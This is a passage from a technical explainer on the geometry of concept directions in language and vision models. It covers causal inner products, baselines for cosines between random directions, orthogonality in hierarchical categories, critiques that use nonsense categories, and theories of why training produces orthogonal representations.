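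The researchers then computed the inner product between every two attributes. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal, but related attributes formed blocks with larger values. The ten verb attributes formed one block, and the four language pairs formed another. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French-to-Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because English and German each have their own capitalisation rules, while French and Spanish have similar ones.

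Part of the block pattern follows arithmetically from directions sharing a language. Suppose the vectors e, f, g and s for English, French, German and Spanish are orthogonal and have length one. The directions g - f and s - f have a dot product of 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5, because both subtract f. The directions f - e and s - g have no language in common and are orthogonal. The same pattern appeared in LLaMA-2, with a large value between English-to-French and French-to-German and a value near zero between English-to-French and German-to-Spanish. Several of the verb attributes share word forms in the same way.

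The ordinary dot product gave a roughly similar picture, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that training may favour output vectors that vary about equally in every direction. There were two clear differences:

- Word frequency, measured with pairs such as bad and terrible, overlapped with many separable attributes under the ordinary dot product and much less under the causal one. Whitening would have this effect if frequency lies along a dominant direction of the output vectors.
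- English-to-French had little overlap with the other language pairs under the ordinary dot product, but the expected overlap with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish under the causal one.

A third inner product, built from random numbers, showed no meaningful structure. It was a weak baseline because the random numbers were all positive. A matrix built from such numbers gives great weight to the sum of all coordinates, which makes many unrelated directions look alike.

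Finally, the researchers used Cov(γ)⁻¹ to convert readouts into encoding directions and added these to the embeddings of 15 contexts that the model would normally continue with "king". The gender direction raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but hardly changed the odds of "King" against "king". The capitalisation direction raised the odds of "King" but hardly changed those of "queen", and the French-to-Spanish direction changed neither much. After "Long live the", a step of 0.2 along the gender direction made "queen" the most likely word, and a step of 0.3 removed "king" from the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", a step of 0.3 made "woman" the most likely word, with "queen" second.

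In every context, these interventions change the log odds by the size of the step times the dot product of the added direction with γ(queen) - γ(king). One can compute this change from the output vectors without running the model. The results confirm that the estimated direction fits this pair of words, but they provide no evidence about how earlier layers use gender.

### Built-in right angles and other limits

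The right angles in LLaMA-2 also follow partly from how the inner product is defined. When two attributes have encoding directions Cov(γ)⁻¹u and Cov(γ)⁻¹v, the covariance of their scores over the vocabulary is uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v, which is the inner product of u and v. The cosine between the two attributes therefore equals the correlation between their scores. Park and colleagues supported their assumption with a plot in which gender and English-to-French scores looked independent, while the scores for two verb endings did not. The plot could reveal forms of dependence that a correlation misses, but using it to check for correlation just measures the angle again.

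The test was still somewhat informative, because the covariance matrix came from the whole vocabulary, not from the 27 attributes, so it was not guaranteed to separate gender from language and keep related language pairs together. The many near-zero values are weaker evidence, because even random directions are nearly orthogonal in a space of this size, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also notes.

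A right angle under this inner product does not show that two attributes are causally separable. English-to-French and German-to-Spanish were nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, but they do not meet the definition of causal separability, because no word can be both English and German. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) nevertheless treats values near zero as a sign of approximate separability between languages.

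The method needs word pairs, so it only works for attributes that single tokens can express. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no single output vector, and the researchers had to leave out pairs containing such words. Other tokens have several uses. The French words "bas" and "est" are also the first parts of "basalt" and "estuary", which adds noise to the language directions. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no natural word pairs and that a single pair can fit several attributes.

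The inner product also applies only to the final layer, where the model takes dot products of embeddings and output vectors, and even there a fixed matrix may be too simple. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) measures distance by how much a change in the embedding alters the model's predictions. For small changes, this distance depends on the covariance of the output vectors, with each word weighted by its current probability, so it varies with the context. When λ = 0, the weights are all equal and the covariance is the Cov(γ) of the 2023 method. When only a few words are likely, the covariance depends almost entirely on those words.

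The 2026 paper also notes a weakness in the king and queen test, which measured only the odds between pairs of words. After "He is my", a step towards feminine words would ideally move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" unchanged. But a step can raise the odds of "mother" against "father" as intended and still make "friend" more likely than either.

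## Right angles by chance and in nested categories

A small cosine between two attributes, like many in the LLaMA-2 test, is informative only if we know what cosine to expect from unrelated attributes.

### Random directions

Let u and v be random directions of length one in a space of d dimensions. The typical size of their cosine follows in four steps:

1. The cosine is u·v. Since v is equally likely to point anywhere, we can turn the axes so that u = (1, 0, ..., 0). The cosine is then the first coordinate of v.
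2. The vectors v and -v are equally likely, so the cosine has a mean of zero.
3. The squares of the d coordinates of v add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d.
4. The variance of the cosine is therefore 1/d, and its standard deviation is 1/√d.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Range of 95% of the angles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 18° to 162° |
| 100 | 0.10 | 79° to 101° |
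| 768 | 0.036 | 86° to 94° |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 87.5° to 92.5° |

### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space

A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with d. The chance that the cosine between two random directions has an absolute value larger than ε is at most 2·exp(-dε²/2). A set of N random directions has fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with such a cosine is less than N²·exp(-dε²/2). If N = exp(dε²/4), the expected number is less than one, so at least one set of N directions has no such pair. For d = 2,048 and ε = 0.2, N is about 780 million. Doubling d squares this number, to about 6·10¹⁷.

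The Welch bound limits how small the cosines can be when there are more directions than dimensions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, use it to describe the overlap between the directions of sparse autoencoders. In its simplest form, it follows from an argument about variance. If we add up the squared lengths of N vectors of length one, the total is N, and the d principal directions share this total between them. The sum of the squared dot products over all pairs equals the sum of the squares of these shares. That sum is smallest when the shares are equal, which gives N²/d. Each vector's dot product with itself accounts for N of this, so the average squared cosine between different vectors is at least

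(N - d) / (d(N - 1))

For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, this is 9,000/9,999,000, or about 0.0009. Its square root is about 0.03, so at least one pair of directions must have a cosine with an absolute value of at least 0.03.

Random directions almost reach this minimum on average, so a low average overlap does not require training. Their typical cosine in 1,000 dimensions is 0.032, although the largest among the 50 million pairs would be about 0.18. Miller and colleagues found that penalising overlap more strongly reduced the overlap between the directions of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, so without the penalty the directions overlapped more than they had to.

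### Choosing a baseline

A cosine of 0.03 between two attributes in 2,048 dimensions is about typical of two unrelated random vectors, so it is weak evidence that training made the attributes orthogonal. A cosine of -0.2 is nine standard deviations from zero, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

Noisy estimates also make directions look more orthogonal than they are. Suppose two unit-length encoding directions have a cosine of 0.4, and small samples add a random error of equal length to each estimate. The errors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to both directions, so the dot product of the estimates stays at about 0.4. But the squared length of each estimate doubles, so the cosine falls to about 0.2.

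1/√d is the right baseline only if the vectors vary equally in every direction. Suppose one of 2,048 coordinates contains 10% of the variance and the others share the rest equally. The cosine between two random vectors then has a standard deviation of about 0.09, four times the value for an even spread. It is therefore safer to take the baseline from real vectors, such as the differences between the embeddings of random pairs of words.

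The baseline cosine is nonzero when the two directions share a term. If u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, the dot product of u - v with v is -1 and the length of u - v is √2, so the cosine between u - v and v is about -0.71.

### Exclusive values

Contrasts between mutually exclusive values, such as the languages a text might be in, often share a term. In the earlier example, English, French and German have orthogonal vectors e, f and g of equal length. The English-to-French contrast is f - e, and the French-to-German contrast is g - f. Because f has opposite signs in the two contrasts, their cosine is -0.5, an angle of 120 degrees.

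If the languages are not equally far apart, the angles change, but some must still be oblique. The contrasts English-to-French, French-to-German and German-to-English add up to zero because they lead back to English. Three nonzero vectors that add up to zero cannot all be orthogonal to one another.

In this symmetric case, the cosine of the angle between two languages' directions equals the correlation between the languages. If each language accounts for a third of the texts, the covariance between being English and being French is 0 - 1/9, and each has a variance of 2/9, so their correlation is -0.5. The directions from the centre of the triangle to two of its corners also have a cosine of -0.5. With n equally common and equally spaced values, the correlation and the cosine are both -1/(n - 1). But the vectors e and f are orthogonal until we subtract the mean of the three language vectors,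 which makes them oblique.

Such a shape is called a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews evidence that the final layers of classification networks place their categories at the corners of a simplex, and that language models learn a similar arrangement.

### Nested categories

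Every mammal is an animal, so the attributes "mammal" and "animal" are dependent, but differently from mutually exclusive values. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of the angles between nested categories. The theory applies to the last step of a language model, in the coordinates of the causal inner product, where whitening has made an attribute's readout and encoding directions the same.

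The vector for animal should make animal words more likely than other words without changing the odds between two animal words or between two other words. As in the king and queen test, the change in the log odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between the two words' output vectors. The right angle then follows in four steps:

1. The odds between "dog" and "owl" must not change when we add the animal vector, so both words have the same dot product with it. All animal words share this value. All other words share another value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero.
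2. The same holds for the mammal vector. The difference mammal minus animal therefore has one dot product with every mammal, another with every other animal, and zero with all other words.
3. Adding this difference changes only the odds of mammals against other animals and of either group against the remaining words. Within the animal category it acts as the contrast between mammals and other animals, which the animal vector must leave unchanged.
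4. Under the causal inner product, the animal vector can leave this contrast unchanged only if it is orthogonal to it.

The difference between two vectors depends on their lengths, so Park and colleagues also set the length of each vector, using its score on the words in its category.

For example, let the animal vector be (1, 0, 0), and let mammals and birds each add a part of their own with the same length:

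- animal = (1, 0, 0)
- mammal = (1, 1, 0)
- bird = (1, 0, 1)

If animal is (1, 0, 0), mammal is (1, 1, 0) and bird is (1, 0, 1), then mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to animal. Mammal and bird have a dot product of 1 and lengths of √2, so their cosine is 0.5, because both contain the animal vector. Subtracting that vector from each leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. If the parts specific to mammal and bird are each k times as long as the animal vector, the cosine between mammal and bird is 1/(1 + k²), or 0.2 for k = 2.

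The same reasoning gives three further right angles. The table compares them with the cosines we would find if all the category vectors were unrelated, orthogonal and equally long:

| Directions that should be orthogonal | Example | Cosine for unrelated vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, and child minus parent | animal, mammal - animal | -0.71 |
| Parent, and the difference between two of its children | animal, bird - mammal | 0 |
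| Difference between two parents, and between two children of one of them | animal - plant, bird - mammal | 0 |
| Parent minus grandparent, and child minus parent | animal - organism, mammal - animal | -0.5 |

A near-zero cosine is therefore informative in the first and last rows, but unrelated vectors would give the same result in the other two.

This geometry can fit many categories into few dimensions because it requires right angles only along each line of descent. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) proves that a hierarchy with L levels and b equally spaced children per category needs at least L + b - 1 dimensions. For ten levels and five children per category, the minimum is 14.

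### Tests on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and embeddings of 2,048 dimensions. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Each category included all the words below it in the hierarchy, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb categories.

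They estimated each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's words score high on average but vary little. To check that the vectors generalise, they estimated each one from 70% of its category's words and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

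Across the noun categories, the cosine between the parent vector and the difference vector (child minus parent) was close to zero, as was the cosine between that difference and parent minus grandparent. Results were similar for the verb categories and for the noun categories in Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. In Gemma's original coordinates, with the mean subtracted but no whitening, the cosines between parent vectors and child minus parent were not close to zero.

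The researchers also calculated what happens when one adds a contrast between two parents, scaled to length one, to a context's embedding. The table shows the average change in the log odds between words of the two parent categories, and between words of two categories below one of them, with standard deviations over the word pairs:

| Contrast added | Change between the parents | Contrast below one parent | Change between the children |
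|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | -0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | -0.15 ± 1.14 |

Adding the plant-to-animal contrast multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. On average, it does not change the odds of a mammal word against a reptile word, but the change in log-odds has a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for a typical pair of words still rise or fall by a factor of about three.

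A random direction would affect the children in much the same way. Whitened output vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction, so when any vector of length one is added, the change in log odds between two random words has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The small changes between the children are therefore consistent with the theory, but they do not show that the nesting of the categories causes them.

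### The objection from invented categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argued that whitening and high dimension produce the same geometry whether or not the categories mean anything. They were responding to a workshop version of the paper from 2024, and ran its code on three further cases:

- Emotions. Words for joy had scores spread around zero along the direction for sadness, although Golechha and colleagues expected opposites to have negative scores.
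- Nonsense categories. They made five lists of about a hundred unrelated words each, such as toaster, penguin and jelly. Plots of these lists showed the same right angles as plots of animals.
- Untrained vectors. Random output vectors, from before any training, gave the same right angles for the animal categories.

The plots look alike partly because they show the same words that defined the axes. If we average the whitened vectors of 100 random words in 2,048 dimensions, the projections of those words onto the average's direction are about √(2,048/100) = 4.5, because each word contributed to the average. The projections of other words are about 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Even a random set of words therefore forms a clear cluster in the plot. The cluster would disappear if the plot showed only words left out of the average.

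The parent categories in the intervention table have the same problem, because Park and colleagues estimated their directions from the full word lists. For two nonsense categories of 50 words each, the average change could reach about 9. So the value of 5.13 for plants and animals is not conclusive by itself, but 14.42 is too large for this problem to explain.

Golechha and colleagues used an imaginary vocabulary of six letters, with orthogonal vectors of length one, to show that the right angles can be exact even for meaningless categories. They grouped the letters a, b and c into a category called "blegg", then divided it into three subcategories of one letter each: "lant" for a, "nant" for b and "blip" for c. The blegg vector is the average, (a + b + c)/3, and the lant vector is a. The dot product of the difference (lant - blegg) with blegg is 1/3 - 1/3 = 0, so the two are at right angles,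 as the theory requires.

Whitening can make all word vectors orthogonal only if the space has at least as many dimensions as words. Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors orthogonal. It does spread the variance equally over all directions, which is also the condition for reaching the Welch bound when vectors have equal lengths. The typical dot product between two of Gemma's whitened token vectors is therefore about 1/√2,048, or 2.2%, of their average squared length, whatever the words mean. Related words can still have large cosines, because this limits only the average over all pairs and related words make up a tiny fraction of them.

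The result for joy and sadness is less damaging to the theory than the other two. The theory implies that words outside a category score zero on its vector, so joy words should score zero on sadness. It does not require opposite meanings to have opposite vectors. Joy and sadness are both emotions, and if their category vectors share a component for emotion, those vectors should even have a positive cosine. Golechha and colleagues object that one could not then steer a model towards sadness by subtracting joy, but one could still add the difference, sadness minus joy.

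Golechha and colleagues also showed that nonsense categories form the same polytopes as animal categories. Park and colleagues represent a set of categories by a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners are the category vectors. Any three vectors that do not lie on a line form a triangle, and in a high-dimensional space a further random vector almost never falls inside it. The existence of such a shape is therefore not evidence about a model, but it would be informative if held-out words gathered near the corners.

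### Random parents, shuffled vectors and separate samples

The published paper by Park and colleagues has three controls that bear on the objection. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between the parent vector and child minus parent moved far from zero, as expected from its value of -0.71 for unrelated vectors. The right angle between parent minus grandparent and child minus parent also disappeared. High dimension alone therefore does not explain either right angle. The control does not test the two relations whose cosine is zero for unrelated vectors anyway.

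In the second control, they shuffled the output vectors among the words but kept the lists. The right angles remained, which confirms part of the objection. A child's list is contained in its parent's list, and this alone produces the right angles, as with the bleggs. In whitened coordinates, the estimates are close to simple averages of the word vectors. If a parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, weighted by their numbers of words, the differences between the children and the parent average to zero, so their dot products with the parent also average to zero for any word vectors.

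For the third control, they drew a separate 70% sample of the words for each category, so that a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The cosines for the real vectors stayed close to zero, while those for the shuffled vectors moved clearly below it. If shuffled words have orthogonal vectors of equal length and the parent has r times as many words as the child, the expected cosine is

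-0.3 / √(r - 0.4)

This value is -0.24 for r = 2 but only -0.10 for r = 10, so the control is most informative for children that make up a large part of their parent. Park and colleagues conclude that the right angles reflect the meaning of the categories, not just the overlap of the lists.

The different forms of each word weaken that conclusion. If the child's sample contains "dogs" and the parent's contains "dog", the real samples still overlap in effect, because the two tokens have similar vectors. Shuffling removes this similarity. Suppose every word had four forms with identical vectors. For r = 2, a nonsense category would then give a cosine of about -0.09 instead of -0.24, much closer to the result for real categories. The test on held-out words has the same weakness. A fairer control would keep all forms of a word together when shuffling.

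Oblique angles between siblings are better evidence than the right angles. The lant and nant vectors are orthogonal, and their cosine becomes -0.5 once we subtract the blegg vector. In the theory's example, mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.5, which falls to 0 when we subtract the animal vector. In Gemma, categories that were close in WordNet, including siblings, had similar vectors. After shuffling, the siblings were nearly orthogonal. Whitening and the nesting of the lists don't explain this difference, since shuffling changed neither. In a test on CLIP by Jiang and colleagues, projecting out a category's name reduced the cosines between its members, which also fits the idea of a shared part.

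### Word statistics, images and mathematics

Similar angles can arise from simple word counts. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often in Wikipedia, and that the effect decays roughly exponentially with distance. They built artificial embeddings in which the dot product of two words depends only on their distance k in the hierarchy:

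1.967·exp(-1.235k)

With separate 70% samples, the cosines between parent vectors and the difference vectors (child minus parent) were close to, but not exactly, zero in these embeddings. The same was true of Gemma-2B's output vectors, while random parents gave very different values. Nava and Wyart conclude that this geometry need not come from a special mechanism for hierarchies.

The formula also shows that averaging can make the parent vector nearly perpendicular to the difference vector, child minus parent. Two single words one step apart have a cosine of 0.29, so the cosine between the parent word and child minus parent is -0.60. In a small tree where a word has two children and each child has two of its own, the cosine between the top category and child minus parent is -0.02 if each category's vector is the average over its own word and all the words below it.

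Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, found the same pattern on average in 44 image and language models. They represented each category by the mean of its members' whitened embeddings and compared real parents with unrelated categories:

| Reference category | Child and reference | Child minus reference, and reference | Child minus reference, and sibling minus reference |
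|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.72 | 0.00 | -0.30 |
| Random category | 0.00 | -0.71 | 0.73 |

The values for a random category follow mostly from arithmetic. The last value would be 0.5 if the siblings were unrelated, so 0.73 suggests that siblings have a cosine of about 0.46. The values for real parents may also result partly from averaging. If a parent's mean is the average of four equally spaced children, the second value is exactly 0 and the third is -0.33.

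A test on mathematical concepts did not find the right angle. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) represented each structure, such as groups or rings, by a language model's internal vectors for a separate set of texts about it. With the estimator of Park and colleagues, the cosine between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector was -0.67 to -0.68, compared with -0.70 for random parents. If the parent and child vectors have equal lengths, -0.67 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.1 between them. The right angle may be absent because a parent's texts did not include those of its children, but the test also used inner layers and whole texts instead of output vectors and single words.

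Gangloff then used contrast directions to test whether a child contains its parent's part. In four models, texts about a structure scored no higher on the broader structures that include it than on unrelated structures equally distant in the hierarchy. The models still represented the inclusions, since a linear probe trained on statements about other structures could distinguish true statements from near misses, such as the claim that a certain non-abelian group is abelian. The probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a true statement above a near miss, was about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one.

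Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, also found hierarchical information in inner layers, using linear maps from a child's internal vector to its parent's. They fitted the maps on some branches of a hierarchy, such as places in Europe and the Americas, and tested them on others, such as places in Asia and Africa. The maps identified the correct parent in 74% to 84% of cases across four models, but in less than 2% when the researchers shuffled the parent labels in the test. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving a child's vector away from the direction of its own parent and towards that of another parent made the model prefer the new parent in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. These tests show that nested categories have usable directions in the inner layers, but did not measure whether those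 directions are orthogonal.

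## Why training places some attributes at right angles

High dimension and nested word lists can produce right angles on their own, but two arguments suggest that training also favours them. One starts from how a language model learns to predict the next word, and the other from an image model's ability to recognise familiar attributes in new combinations.

### A model of next-word prediction

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains linear and orthogonal directions with a simple model of text. Each possible next word has a value of 0 or 1 for every hidden attribute, and no two words have the same list of values. A context fixes some of the attributes and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next word may be king or queen.

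The attributes may depend on one another, and a graph shows how. Once we know the values of an attribute's neighbours in the graph, the other attributes give no more information about it.

As in the LLaMA-2 test, the log odds of "queen" against "king" are the dot product of the context's vector with the offset between the two words' output vectors. An attribute has a linear representation if the offsets for all its word pairs point the same way.

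### How offsets become parallel

Suppose gender is independent of the other attributes and 40% of words are feminine. If the model has learned this, then in every context that leaves gender open, the log odds of queen against king are ln(0.4/0.6) = -0.41, and the log odds of woman against man are the same. The offsets from king to queen and from man to woman therefore have the same dot product with each of these context vectors, so they can differ only in components orthogonal to all of those vectors.

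This argument is weak in two cases. If half of the words are feminine, the log odds are zero, so the offsets are orthogonal to these contexts but could still point in different directions. If gender depends on n neighbouring attributes, the offsets need not be parallel, and the theory only confines them to a subspace of up to 2ⁿ dimensions.

Contexts that determine gender have a stronger effect. When only a feminine word can follow, king is impossible, so the log odds of queen against king should be infinite. Gradient descent, which adjusts the vectors in small steps to reduce the prediction error, can approach infinite log odds only by making the vectors longer and longer. The offsets queen minus king and woman minus man must both separate the same feminine context from the same masculine one. Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the context vectors stay fixed, both offsets converge to the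 direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin.

If training also changes the context vectors, the offsets also align with the difference between the two contexts. Each step adds a multiple of each vector to the other. For example, if the context difference starts at (1, 0) and the offset at (0, 1), and the first step adds half of each to the other, they become (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), with a cosine of 0.8. The next step is smaller because the error has fallen, but it raises the cosine to 0.90, and the cosine approaches 1 as the steps continue. An attribute has a matched representation when its context and word directions coincide. The proof treats one attribute at a time, uses a simplified measure of error, and assumes that the starting vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, which is nearly true of random vectors in many dimensions.

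### The orthogonality theorem

The theorem states that two attributes have orthogonal offsets if they are separated in the dependence graph, under three conditions:

- Every combination of attribute values has a positive probability.
- The model has learned the true probabilities of the words that each relevant context allows.
- The attributes have matched representations.

The proof requires only that the two attributes are not directly linked. They can still be correlated through a third attribute, so even under the theorem, attributes at right angles need not be independent.

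When two words differ only in the first attribute, and learning the second attribute does not change their relative odds, the offset between their vectors has the same dot product with a context that fixes the second attribute as with one that leaves it open. The offset is then orthogonal to the difference between those contexts. With matched representations, that difference points along the second attribute's own offsets.

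The odds stay the same even if the attributes are directly linked. In the earlier table with a correlation of 0.5, the combination (+1, +1) has a probability of 37.5% and (-1, +1) has 12.5%, so the odds are 3 to 1. If the context fixes the second attribute at +1, these probabilities rise to 75% and 25%, and the odds are still 3 to 1.

Correlation instead conflicts with the assumption that the offsets are parallel. When the second attribute is -1, the odds for the first are 1 to 3. A context that fixes neither attribute should therefore have a dot product of ln 3 = 1.10 with one offset of the first attribute and -1.10 with the other, which is impossible if the two offsets point the same way.

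The conflict becomes less important as training continues. Suppose the model gives each impossible word a millionth of the probability of its possible counterpart. The dot product between an attribute's offset and its own context difference is then 2·ln(1,000,000) = 27.6. If both offsets of the first attribute were the same, the correlation would require a dot product of only 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.2 with the second attribute's context difference. For matched vectors of equal length, the cosine between the two attributes would be 2.2/27.6 = 0.08, despite the correlation of 0.5. The cosine would fall further as the model became more certain. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation: the vectors are long, but the data require only modest dot products between different attributes.

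### Right angles between dependent attributes

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues simulated data with 3 to 7 attributes and random dependence graphs, and gave the model as many dimensions as attributes. Offsets of the same attribute had an average cosine of 0.972 to 0.997 among output vectors and 0.971 to 0.985 among context vectors. The average cosine between output offsets and context offsets was 0.973 to 0.990, so the two sets of representations were closely matched.

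With enough dimensions, different attributes became nearly orthogonal whether or not they were dependent. This is consistent with independent attributes having orthogonal directions, but it counts against correlated attributes having oblique ones. A right angle in such a model is not evidence that two attributes are independent in the data.

However, the simulated dependences were weak, because the researchers drew each conditional probability at random from between 0.3 and 0.7. Two attributes joined by a single link have a correlation of at most 0.4, and about 0.13 on average. Even if every cosine had equalled the correlation, many dependent pairs would have looked nearly orthogonal.

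The near-right angles in LLaMA-2 could arise by chance, so the match between context and word directions is a more distinctive prediction to test. The researchers averaged the change in the context embedding between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences, then compared this average with 27 directions computed from word pairs. The average change was closest to the directions for similar language changes, though its cosines with them were well below those in the simulations.

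In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested dependent attributes in small transformers. They generated sequences from five hidden processes and merged the five outputs at each moment into a single token, so the data did not mark the outputs separately. A model needs 10 dimensions to track the processes separately, two for each, and 242 to track every joint state.

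When the processes were independent, 95% of the variance in the model's internal vectors came to lie in 11 dimensions, and the planes for different processes became nearly orthogonal. The model also represented the processes separately when each depended on the outputs of those before it. These processes were correlated, but each token gave separate information about each one.

The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. This makes it less accurate to track each process separately, because an observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, and that uncertainty links the estimates of all five processes. The models' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, they later expanded into additional dimensions, which improved the predictions.

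The saving in dimensions explains why a model would use separate planes, but not why the planes found in experiments are at right angles. Two oblique planes that meet only at the origin take up four dimensions, the same number as two orthogonal planes.

### Recognising new combinations

The 2026 paper by Uselis and colleagues approaches the question from compositional generalisation, the ability to recognise familiar attributes in new combinations. A model may have seen many cats on people but no people on cats, and should still recognise both in a picture of the latter. The argument takes the embeddings as given and considers linear classifiers that gradient descent trains on some of the combinations. It has three premises:

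- Divisibility: for every combination of attributes, some region of the embedding space receives exactly those labels.
- Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations are correct on all combinations.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

For k attributes with two values each, the theorem covers two kinds of permitted set. One is any set of 2^(k-1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half of them. The other is a single combination plus the k combinations that differ from it in exactly one attribute. In either case, the theorem implies that the embeddings must follow the additive model exactly, with orthogonal encoding directions.

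### Two colours and two shapes

For two attributes, both rules permit the sets that contain three of the four combinations. Take red and blue squares and circles. When a flat boundary can separate two groups, gradient descent converges to the one with the widest margin, halfway across the shortest gap between the groups. We can scale the classifier so that the nearest points on either side score +1 and -1. The conclusion then follows in five steps:

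1. Leave out the blue circle. The blue square is now the only blue example, so it lies exactly on the margin and has a colour score of -1.
2. Each of the four items is the only example of its colour in one of the four training sets. By stability, the colour classifier is always the same, so both red items score +1 and both blue items score -1. Shape does not affect the colour score, and by the same reasoning colour does not affect the shape score.
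3. Without the blue circle, the shortest gap runs from the blue square to some point between the two red items. Without the red circle, it runs from some point between the two blue items to the red square. By stability, these gaps are the same vector. If squares score +1 for shape, the shape score can only fall or stay the same along the first gap, and can only rise or stay the same along the second. It must therefore stay the same, which means that both gaps run from the blue square to the red square.
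4. The same argument for circles gives the same vector from the blue circle to the red circle. The colour offset is thus the same for both shapes, as in the additive model.
5. The colour weights are parallel to this offset. Changing the shape leaves the colour score unchanged, so the shape offset is orthogonal to the colour offset.

The four embeddings form a rectangle. If we use the earlier oblique directions instead, (1, 0) for colour and (0.6, 0.8) for shape, they form a slanted parallelogram: the blue square is at (0, 0), the red square at (1, 0), the blue circle at (0.6, 0.8) and the red circle at (1.6, 0.8). The colour classifier then depends on which item is missing:

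| Missing item | Direction of the colour weights | Missing item classified correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | (1, 0) | No |
| Red circle | (0.8, -0.6) | Yes |
| Blue square | (0.8, -0.6) | Yes |
| Red square | (1, 0) | No |

Without the blue circle, for instance, the boundary is at a first coordinate of 0.5, halfway between the two squares. The blue circle's first coordinate is 0.6, so the classifier labels it red. The weights (0.8, -0.6) are parallel to the exact readout from the dual basis and would classify all four items correctly, but training produces them in only two cases.

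Colour and shape are correlated in all four of these training sets. If the three items are equally common, the correlation is -0.5 when the blue circle or the red square is missing, and 0.5 when the red circle or the blue square is missing. The theorem requires a right angle in all four cases, so the angle cannot reflect the correlation in the classifier's training data.

### Necessity and its premises

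Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for two-valued attributes. If embeddings are additive and have orthogonal directions, classifiers can meet the premises. This geometry is therefore both necessary and sufficient for meeting them. Whether a real model needs it depends on whether the premises are reasonable demands.

Stability is the most restrictive premise. In the example with two colours and two shapes, if the embeddings are additive and the two offsets have equal length, every classifier identifies the missing item correctly at any angle between 60 and 120 degrees. Requiring identical probabilities narrows this range to exactly 90 degrees. Without stability, perfect classification does not require the additive model. Linear classifiers perfectly separate some constructed embeddings in which a sum of one part per attribute explains as little as 32% of the variance.

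Oblique additive embeddings also contain enough information to handle a new combination. In the parallelogram, blue square plus red circle minus red square gives (0.6, 0.8), the position of the missing blue circle. A method that first filled in this embedding could then train a correct classifier. A particular training method together with strict stability therefore requires orthogonality, but other ways to generalise do not.

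For unit-length embeddings, such as CLIP's, an exact additive model forces right angles even without these premises. But the theorem does not explain why an encoder would learn additive embeddings. It covers classifiers retrained on different training sets with the encoder held fixed, whereas real encoders are usually trained once, on a single dataset.

### Measurements on vision models

To see how closely trained models fit the theory, Uselis and colleagues examined image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from images with captions, and DINO from images alone. The main tests used three sets of images with controlled attributes:

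- PUG-Animal, computer-generated animals that vary in species, background, size and texture.
- dSprites, simple shapes that vary in six attributes, including colour and position.
- MPI3D, photographs of objects that vary in seven attributes, including the height of the camera.

The researchers subtracted the mean embedding and estimated the component for each attribute value, such as "red", by averaging all embeddings with that value. The datasets are balanced across combinations of attribute values, so the attributes are uncorrelated and the averages are not tilted towards each other, as contrast directions from ordinary data would be.

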